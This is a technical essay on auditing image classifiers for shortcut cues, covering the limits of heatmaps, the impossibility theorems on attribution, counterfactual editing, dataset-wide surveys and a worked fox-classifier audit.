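Some cues are spread over the whole photograph. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that overall image statistics can distinguish classes, so the evidence for a label need not be in any one place. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists ordinary causes of such cues. Camera motion blurs an image, errors in converting between colour formats shift its hues, and compression or faulty transmission adds noise. That paper confined the effects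 to part of the image, such as a vertical stripe, so a correct heatmap had a region to highlight. In a real collection the effects could cover the whole image, as the scanner's trace may have done in the hip X-rays. Even in the dog-breed study, where the blurred backgrounds did have a location, heatmaps barely highlighted them.

A heatmap of a cue without a location may not even look odd. Take an invented classifier whose "fox" score is simply the average red value $r_i$ of the photograph's $N$ pixels:

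$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The classifier's score has a slope of $1/N$ with respect to every pixel's red value, so the input gradient gives a uniform map, which might at least puzzle an auditor. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each slope by the pixel's red value $r_i$, giving $r_i/N$. If the fox has a red value of 200 and the grass 50, the map is four times as bright on the fox as on the grass. An auditor would probably take this map as a sign that the classifier recognises the animal.

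The fox's pixels do contribute more red, so the arithmetic is correct, but the classifier cannot distinguish a fox from a brick. If the fox covers a tenth of the photograph, the score is $0.1 \times 200 + 0.9 \times 50 = 65$. An empty meadow gets the same score if a slight colour cast raises its red values from 50 to 65.

### Photographs the auditor did not choose

A heatmap or a sufficient set describes one decision, but a shortcut may affect only certain photographs. The classifier relies heavily on the grass when the fox's face is hidden but very little when the face is visible, so an auditor who inspects only clear portraits of foxes will see little reason to suspect the shortcut.

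Cohen and colleagues warn that a spurious correlation may affect only a handful of images in which rare features occur together. They show two faces that the same classifier labelled "pointy nose". Altering the first face to lower its "pointy nose" score also lowered its "smiling" score, but altering the second face in the same way left its "smiling" score no lower. An auditor who checked only the second face would have missed the connection.

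Correlations in the training labels are an imperfect guide to which photographs to inspect. The labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but altering faces to lower the "big nose" score left the "male" score unchanged on average. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, yet lowering the "pointy nose" score lowered the "smiling" score by an average of 29% as much. Part of that drop may have occurred because the generator changed the mouth along with the nose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can also miss a cue if it cannot draw the change.

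### Different models with the same heatmap value

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for heatmap methods that are both complete and linear, a pixel's value need not reveal how the model responds to that pixel. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's score for the photograph and its score for the baseline image, or its average score if there are several baselines. (This is unrelated to complete pixel sets.) A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of each pixel, every pixel gets the value that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

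The theorem has two further premises. First, the baseline must differ from the photograph by more than the changes the auditor is asking about, which is normally true of a black baseline unless the pixel is nearly black. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with different behaviour further away, as ordinary neural networks are.

A model with a single pixel is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the auditor asks whether changing the brightness by up to 0.1 affects the score. Completeness alone fixes the pixel's heatmap value at $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Here are three possible models:

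| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Models A and B both get a value of 0, although small changes in brightness affect only B. Model C gets a positive value even though, like A, it is unaffected by small changes. The value depends on how the model's output changes when a pixel is black, which is not what the auditor asked about.

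Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local model behaviour can occur with any heatmap value. An auditor who sees only the value therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. In the worst case, the chance of catching a sensitive model and the chance of clearing an insensitive one add up to at most 1. The result holds for single pixels and also for groups, such as those in a watermark.

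The theorem concerns the worst case among all models its premises allow, including models that no training run would produce. It therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show that any particular heatmap is wrong. To see whether the problem also occurs in less extreme cases, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. At $x=1$, for suitable baselines, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

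They also trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, including CIFAR-10, and tested whether heatmaps could identify the pixels the output was most sensitive to. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. This experiment has limited relevance to rulers and tags, because it changed one pixel at a time by at most a tenth of its range.

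The theorem does not cover the input gradient, which answers the question correctly for sufficiently small changes because it measures how the score responds to them. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM and RISE, because their values do not have to add up to the difference in scores, but this is no evidence that they are reliable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a very complicated model. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. To address this, it proposes scoring groups of features together. This would suit the fox example, where the classifier keeps the label only when the fox's body and the grass are both present, if the method puts them in the same group.

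Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how abruptly the score can change. An auditor who suspects a particular mark can start by removing it, which takes far fewer runs.

### Rankings that change with retraining

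In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published a theorem about rankings of features by importance. It states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. The three words have narrow meanings here:

| Property | Meaning in the theorem |
|---|---|
| Faithful | if a feature has a higher attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher |
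| Stable | the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce |
| Complete | every pair of features has an order, with no ties |

The only premise is the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. For example, if rulers and irregular borders nearly always appear together in photographs of malignant lesions, one training run might produce a classifier that relies mostly on the ruler, and the next might produce one that relies mostly on the border.

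The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put either the ruler or the border first. Suppose it puts the ruler first, since the argument is the same either way. A stable ranking then puts the ruler first for every model, but a faithful ranking must put the border first for the model that gives the border more importance, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, and the central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property.

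The premise may not hold for a given image classifier. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold when the training procedure treats the correlated features symmetrically, so that swapping two features swaps their roles in the model. That is reasonable for two columns in a table of measurements, but a convolutional network has no such symmetry between a ruler and the border of a mole, because it may find straight lines easier to learn. Still, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a retrained ResNet18 could rarely classify the pixels chosen for the original network, which suggests that retraining can change which evidence a network uses.

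The theorem does not directly affect the audit of one fixed network. The auditor needs to know what this network relies on, and does not need a ranking that also fits networks nobody has deployed. Without the stability requirement, the contradiction disappears, because sorting the features by their attributions in this network gives a faithful ranking, and a complete one if there are no ties. The Rashomon property also fails for a single model, because the ruler cannot rank both above and below the border in the same model. Caraker and colleagues make much the same distinction between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models learns. They are less careful in their introduction, where they describe the three properties as incompatible "for any single model trained on collinear features".

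The theorem does matter when a developer retrains the classifier, or when an auditor trains a stand-in because the real product is unavailable. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which gives stable results but allows features to tie. That average could mislead an auditor, because it might give the ruler and the border equal importance even though the deployed network relies almost entirely on the ruler.

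Nor does satisfying the theorem's definition of "faithful" show that an explanation matches the network. It only requires the ranking to agree with the attributions, which could themselves be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues address that more basic problem, and their theorem does apply to a fixed network, because an auditor with one heatmap cannot tell which of several possible models produced it. (Caraker and colleagues summarise that earlier theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since Integrated Gradients has both.)

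### Training a model to have good-looking heatmaps

Developers can also use heatmaps during training. Explanation-guided training adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network when its heatmaps agree with regions people have marked as relevant. Developers hope the network will then learn to use those regions.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this hope with a benchmark of their own. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then measured accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues, where a network that relied on the cue would do badly. For ResNet18, the four training terms had these effects:

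| Training term | What it does | Effect on heatmaps | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | penalises heatmap values outside the object | clear improvement | small and inconsistent improvement |
| Alignment | rewards heatmaps that match the object's outline | clear improvement | small and inconsistent improvement |
| Sufficiency | adds training images that show only the object | modest improvement | clear improvement for squares and strongly linked backgrounds |
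| Uncertainty | discourages confident answers when the object is covered | no consistent improvement | rarely any improvement |

Training terms that acted on the heatmap itself improved its appearance without a matching change in what the network relied on. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of the heatmap that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network object-only images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gap between the heatmap and accuracy gains may be wider than this, because Dembinsky and colleagues reported results at the training strength that gave the best accuracy with random cues, which favours the accuracy results.

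They also measured reliance directly by comparing each network's accuracy on images showing only the object with its accuracy on images showing only the cue. Object-only training again produced the clearest shift towards the object. Part of that shift could be familiarity, since the test used the same plain background as the extra training images. Accuracy on images with random cues does not have this problem, and it also indicates a shift towards the object.

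The colour cast was the hardest cue to remove, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the object. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on this cue, but their gains were still small and irregular.

The heatmaps can improve more than the behaviour because Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the input gradient, which measures only the effect of tiny changes. The gradient can be close to zero at the coloured square even though removing the square would change the label, just as it was zero in the one-input network whose output had levelled off. The results across methods fit this explanation. Heatmaps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, improved along with the input gradient, while those from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers patches improved less.

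When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four terms against the strongest version of the coloured square, accuracy with random cues rose, the network relied more on the object, and the heatmaps looked better. But the heatmaps had become less faithful, according to a test that replaced the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. They suggest that training shifted the heatmaps towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

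An auditor should ask whether the developer used explanations in training and, if so, which method produced them. A clean heatmap from that method or a close relative is weak evidence, because the developer has already optimised for it. Heatmaps can also be deliberately manipulated to hide a spurious cue that the model still uses.

### How much a clean picture is worth

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that a tool can be useful without finding every fault. Colin and colleagues found that people predicted the husky classifier's answers much better after studying heatmaps, and people could notice the snow without a guarantee that the heatmaps would reveal every fault. The study of Alzheimer's scans also recommends heatmaps for checking whether a classifier picks up irrelevant features, even when its accuracy is low or there are few scans. Chaszczewicz, who is generally critical of such methods,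 accepts that they can provide useful supplementary output but denies that they are reliable for every task.

This defence is sound for heatmaps that reveal something suspicious, which an auditor can then investigate. It is much weaker for heatmaps that look clean. Suppose that one in five classifiers relies on a tag in the corner of the image, and that a heatmap marks the corner for 60% of those classifiers and for 10% of the others. A marked corner then raises the chance that the classifier relies on the tag from 20% to 60%, while an unmarked corner lowers it only to 10%.

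These invented figures assume that the heatmap reveals the tag fairly well. If explanation-guided training lowered the detection rate from 60% to 20%, a clean heatmap would reduce the chance of reliance only from 20% to 18%. For a colour cast that leaves no distinctive mark on the heatmap, the chance would stay at 20%, however many clean heatmaps the auditor inspected.

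## Confirming a suspicion and checking a whole dataset

A heatmap that highlights the corner of an X-ray suggests that the classifier may be relying on something there, but the heatmap alone cannot confirm it. The auditor has to find out how many images show the same pattern, and then change the suspected cue while leaving everything else the same. It helps to write down a falsifiable claim beforehand, such as "Adding this tag to 100 X-rays will change more labels to 'pre-puberty' than adding a blank white rectangle of the same size."

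### Grouping the pictures of a whole dataset

Tens of thousands of heatmaps are too many to study one by one, but a program can group similar ones so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used this kind of clustering to find shortcuts, including a tag naming the source on some photographs in a collection of horse images. Horses appear in many positions, so heatmaps that highlight the animal vary a lot, while heatmaps that highlight a tag in a fixed place are nearly identical and form a tight group. The method needs no labelling in advance, but Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that it provides no statistical test.

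Comparing where heatmaps highlight would not group skin photographs in which a ruler lies at a different angle each time. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) instead compare what the heatmaps highlight. They blank out each image except where its Grad-CAM map is brightest, then pass the result to CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which turns pictures with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Rulers should therefore produce similar lists wherever they lie. The method builds on several programs, one of which groups images by the classifier's errors as well as by content. That program may miss a shortcut that gives the right label throughout the test set.

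An auditor can also count sufficient pixel sets. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025), people label parts such as the head, wings and background in 15% of the images in two collections, and a program transfers these labels to the other images by matching features. (On a collection with known parts, the program labelled 84% of the segments correctly.) The program then uses beam search to find minimal sufficient sets, lists the parts in each, and looks for a small number of these lists that together cover all the images.

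Two of Rathore and Tadepalli's choices would have to change for an audit. They count each image only under the first list that fits, so a fox photograph with one sufficient set on the face and another on the grass might count only as "face". They also removed the background from one version of their explanations because they considered it uninformative, but it may be the most informative part for someone looking for shortcuts.

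### Two surveys of ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for shortcuts feature by feature. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because such networks' features tend to match things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight for the class and kept the five features with the highest products, 1,160 in all.

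Five crowd workers judged each feature from the five images with the strongest response, the heatmaps, and copies altered to strengthen the feature. For 160 features, a majority of the workers decided that the feature showed a separate object or the background. These features affected 93 classes, and all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" were of this kind. In a second round of judgements, 152 of the 160 features still marked the same thing in images with a weaker response, so Singla and Feizi could extend the labels to many more images without further human work.

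They then added random noise to the marked regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the "drake" images (male ducks). Noise on regions such as the water lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. This strongly suggests that the model relies on the water, but the test disturbs the water without removing it, and noise may damage a smooth surface more than feathers.

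Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, wanted to know whether a cue could produce the label by itself. They looked for combinations of features that vary together among the training images of a class, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The logit for class $k$ then splits exactly into one contribution per component and a constant:

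$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training images. For each component, a program started from a grey picture and adjusted it to increase $\alpha_l$. If the resulting picture showed a feeder without a bird, and the network still confidently predicted "hummingbird", the feeder was probably enough to produce that prediction. A researcher reviewed ten components for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious.

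| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 |
| Human work | 5,800 crowd judgements, then 800 to check the results | about 13 hours for one researcher, plus a second person's check |
| Features judged spurious | 160 of 1,160 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes affected | 93 (40%) | 233 (23%) |
| Test of behaviour | noise on the marked regions | real photographs of the cue alone |

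Neither percentage measures how common shortcuts are. Singla and Feizi chose many of their classes because several models did especially well or badly on them, and they counted any important feature outside the object. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only cues that seemed sufficient on their own to produce the label.

Neuhaus and colleagues' test with real photographs is the more convincing of the two. They searched nine million images for ones that showed a cue without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", in some cases with bees sitting on them, and labelled graffiti "freight car". Because the photographs are real, fills or clumsy edits can't explain these errors. However, the benchmark they built from such images includes only photographs that at least two of the four networks got wrong. It therefore proves that the errors happen, but it doesn't measure how often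 a feeder gets the label "hummingbird".

They also tested other networks on 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues. They measured the chance that a real image of the class gets a higher class score than an image of the cue alone. They call this a spurious score, but it differs from the share of changed labels that Adebayo and colleagues measured. ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.80 when trained only on the usual ImageNet, and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version with separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders.

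### Cues that people cannot see

Both surveys work only if someone recognises the cue. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably, so no one would notice that cue in a heatmap. OSCAR, the method Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, compares the audited model with two others. The attribute model learns to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. The baseline model learns the original task from data in which the attribute does not predict the label.

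The program makes a heatmap of every test image for each model, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by average brightness. The median rank of each region over all images gives one ranking per model. If $r$ is the correlation between two rankings, with T for the audited model, A for the attribute model and B for the baseline, the main measure is the partial correlation

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

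It measures how far the audited model ranks regions like the attribute model, beyond what both have in common with the baseline. An invented example has a classifier for blond hair that may rely on gender:

| Region | Baseline model | Audited model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here $r_{TA}$ is 0.8, $r_{TB}$ is 0.4 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.2, so the partial correlation is 0.80. About three quarters of it comes from the jaw, which both the audited model and the gender model rank much higher than the baseline does. OSCAR displays these shares as a map.

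Achara and colleagues deliberately trained biased models. In two of the collections, only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the link between label and attribute. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. When more of the training images broke the link, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

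A simpler check would have missed this difference. Achara and colleagues tested how well a small statistical model could predict a person's gender from the features of a hair-colour network. The AUC was 0.98 for the biased network and 0.97 for the baseline, so both networks' features contained gender information, although the biased network was much less accurate on its worst-performing group.

They also used the maps to reduce the influence of gender-linked regions and increase that of task-linked regions. This raised ResNet50's accuracy on the group of faces it classified least accurately from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the values in the maps were shuffled to different positions, accuracy averaged 21.1%, which is strong evidence that the original maps found the right places. The same adjustment made little difference on chest X-rays, where the cue seems to be spread over the image.

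OSCAR users still need to suspect a particular attribute, because someone has to label it. Hospitals often know which scanner made an X-ray, so an auditor of a hip-fracture model could train the attribute model on scanner types. The images also have to be roughly aligned, or the regions won't correspond from one image to the next. The significance test treats the regions as independent, although neighbouring regions are often nearly identical. For example, ResNet50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, which the program enlarges and cuts into 196 or more blocks. The small p-values therefore probably overstate the certainty.

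### Replacing the background

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can replace the background and see whether the predicted label changes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

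The generator may have altered the objects too, which could explain some of the average drop. Placing each object in a new background of the same kind, such as a swan on a different lake, would show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also criticise CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark of animal photographs with an easy set and a hard set that is meant to have less typical backgrounds. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. But when the researchers used heatmaps to locate the evidence for each wrong label, they found that the background caused a similar share of the errors in both sets, 6.2% in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

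This is a fair warning against reading every drop in accuracy as reliance on the background, but the shares may be too low. Suppose a classifier labels a fox on snow "coyote" because of the animal's shape, but would label the same fox correctly on grass. The heatmap for "coyote" would highlight the animal, so the error would count as object-driven even though the change of background caused it. Only running the classifier on the same fox with both backgrounds would reveal this.

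### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

If a cue is a separate object, the auditor can add it to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it. Winkler and colleagues, for example, added scale bars to photographs of moles. An image generator can make changes that are too complicated to paste in. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, use one to add a disease to a real chest X-ray from a text prompt while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy, to test whether classifiers treat one disease as a sign of others. If adding an enlarged heart raises the score for a hernia, the classifier may be responding to general signs of illness.

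All four classifiers tested showed this pattern to some extent. Even Ark+, the least affected, gave every other finding a higher probability after RoentMod added a lung mass.

Whether these are shortcuts depends on what else the generator changed. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays and found 93% realistic, though Cooke and colleagues did not mix in real X-rays for comparison. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the edited X-rays. But the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays where RoentMod was supposed to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% for each of the other requests. A classifier that gives these X-rays a higher score for an enlarged heart may be right. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when the score rises for a disease that the readers did not see.

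Cooke and colleagues then trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. On data from other hospitals, it was more accurate than a comparable model for five of the six diseases. But because each edit was meant to add only one disease, the classifier also learned a new shortcut, and tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present.

### Edits without an image generator

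In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (September 2026) object to using an image generator to turn a scan labelled "healthy" into one labelled "diseased", because the generator may add its own details, as it can when rebuilding an image from features. Their method instead uses the classifier's sufficient and complete pixel sets, which ReX computes in advance for images labelled "diseased".

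For a scan labelled "healthy", the program finds the most similar scan labelled "diseased" and makes a sorted list of the brightness values in the diseased scan's pixel set. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of that pixel set, and shifts the brightness of each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value on the list. If the label stays the same, the program takes larger steps, and if that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. A user can also choose the rectangle's position, for example to test one part of the brain.

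With complete pixel sets, the method changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin photographs within a fixed limit on visible change. The limit was looser for the skin photographs. Two generators needed much larger changes. They succeeded more often on skin photographs once the limit was loose enough, but sometimes by producing what looked like a different lesion.

These edits can show that a classifier is sensitive to brightness in a certain place, but they provide weaker evidence about tumours. The sorted list keeps the original pixels' brightness values but not their arrangement, so the edited patch may not look like a tumour. A classifier might change its label for almost any unusual patch. Repeating the edit with values from a healthy scan would help rule this out. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't require realistic pictures, and that an auditor should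 find out if a medically meaningless edit changes the label. Such a change is worth reporting as a weakness, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relies on a particular cue in ordinary scans.

### Agents that propose and test the cue

All these tests start with a cue that somebody has thought of. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, October 2025) uses a language model to come up with the cues instead. The agent receives a classifier and a concept, such as "vase". It looks at the images with the highest scores, proposes explanations, and writes short programs that generate or edit images to test them. Once it concludes, for example, that the classifier gives higher scores to vases with flowers, a second language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the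 scores do not differ enough, the agent starts another round with these results. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known preferences. They did this by lowering an object detector's score whenever a second program did not find a chosen attribute. The agent's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores on new images better than the conclusions of similar agents that did not check their own results.

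The agent did much worse when a classifier had two alternative cues. Of five classifiers that needed both of two attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, it identified both attributes for four. Of five that accepted either attribute, it identified both for only one, and neither for three. It could have the same difficulty with the fox classifier, which accepts either the face or the body with grass. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer model might do better. But it would still need to be told to keep looking after it finds the first cue.

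The agent's image generator can also mislead it. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator nearly always drew a man, which makes it harder to test whether a tie detector relies on men. Li and colleagues therefore checked several conclusions on real photographs. YOLOv8, an object detector for driving, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 when there was a crosswalk and 0.07 when there was not, but photographs with and without crosswalks also differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are. For CLIP and wine glasses, the difference almost disappeared on real photographs, with averages of 0.21 and 0.20.

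*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs neither training data nor test photographs. The program searches for words that lead an image generator to produce pictures with a high class score, and a language model then writes a report on what the pictures have in common. This could suggest cues to an auditor who has only the model. But here too, some of these common features may come from the generator.

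### When an edit changes more than the cue

Any edit may change something besides the cue. A generator may add an enlarged heart, a cut-out may leave a bright fringe around the animal, and a new background may not match the light on the fur. If the score falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

The best protection is a control edit that goes through the same steps without changing the cue. For a tag, it could be a blank rectangle in the same place. For a background, it could be another background of the same kind, and for a generator, a prompt that asks for no new finding. The auditor then attributes to the cue only the difference between the two edits:

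$$\text{effect of the cue} = \text{accuracy after the control edit} - \text{accuracy after the cue edit}$$

This control works only if the side effects are equally large in both edits. A fringe left by green grass shows up more on snow than on other grass, so the control might understate the damage. A second editing method with different flaws helps, because a fringe from cutting and pasting is unlikely to return when a generator repaints the background. It also helps to ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to list every difference between the original and the edit, though a network can respond to changes too faint for people to see. Unedited photographs that contain the cue without the object avoid the problem, if enough of them exist.

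### A worked audit of the fox classifier

Suppose an auditor randomly selects 200 photographs of foxes on grass and searches each for a minimal sufficient set. In 30 of them, more than half of the set's pixels lie on the grass. That is 15% of the sample, and the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 21%.

This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not yet show how the classifier behaves. The count depends on the fill, and the search may have missed other sufficient sets in any of the 200 photographs.

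The auditor therefore writes down the prediction that foxes will lose their label more often on snow than on unfamiliar grass. To test it, the auditor selects 100 new fox photographs, again at random, cuts out each fox and pastes it onto both backgrounds at the same size and position. Using foxes from the 30 suspicious photographs would probably exaggerate the effect for foxes in general.

| Picture | Correct labels out of 100 |
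|---|---|
| Original photograph | 94 |
| Same fox on other grass | 92 |
| Same fox on snow | 71 |

Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and replacing grass with snow lowers it by another 21. Because each fox appears on both backgrounds, the auditor can count the foxes that are labelled correctly on only one. If 23 are labelled correctly only on grass and 2 only on snow, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point drop is about 12 to 30 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

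The test shows that, for foxes like these, the classifier's output depends on the animal's surroundings enough to cause errors. It also shows that the classifier can recognize most of the foxes without the grass, since 71 keep their label.

A drop in accuracy from 92% on grass to 71% on snow doesn't establish that grass supports the label "fox". Snow might instead support another label, such as "wolf". To find out, the auditor can look at the 29 wrong answers and paste the same foxes onto sand and asphalt. If accuracy stays near 92% on those backgrounds, the problem is the snow. If it falls to about 71% on every background except grass, the classifier probably relies on grass.

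The fringe around the cut-outs could also cause the errors. To test this, the auditor can paste foxes photographed on snow onto other snowy backgrounds. If the classifier's labels don't change, neither snow nor pasting is enough to cause the errors. A few dozen real photographs of foxes on snow would be a better test, because they have no fringe.

To connect the two parts of the audit, the auditor must also run the search on the 100 new foxes. Suppose 15 of them have a minimal set mostly on grass. If 10 of those 15 lose their label on snow, compared with 13 of the other 85, the sets help predict which photographs will fail. If the proportions are about equal, the sets did not predict the drop in accuracy, though the drop is still real.

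Finally, nothing so far shows what the classifier does with images that contain grass but no fox. To find out whether it would report a fox in them, an auditor has to run it on images of empty meadows and of meadows where a red-brown dog has its head down. A classifier could need grass to recognise some foxes without ever mistaking a dog for one.

Another person can repeat the audit only if the report contains more than the percentages:

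| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and how the program resizes and rescales images | retraining can change which pixels are sufficient |
| Which photographs, and how the auditor chose them | a hand-picked sample can produce almost any share |
| Search method, fill, stopping rule and random seed | each can move the set onto or off the grass |
| Rule for "mostly on grass", and who drew the fox's outline | a set on the edge of the fur could count either way |
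| Cut-out tool, background pictures, size and position of each fox | they determine the side effects of the edit |
| Label and class score for every fox on every background | the totals hide which foxes changed |
| The prediction, with its date, and every other edit the auditor tried | one striking result among twenty attempts may be luck |

The edited pictures themselves should go with the report, since a reader may notice a flaw in them that the auditor missed.
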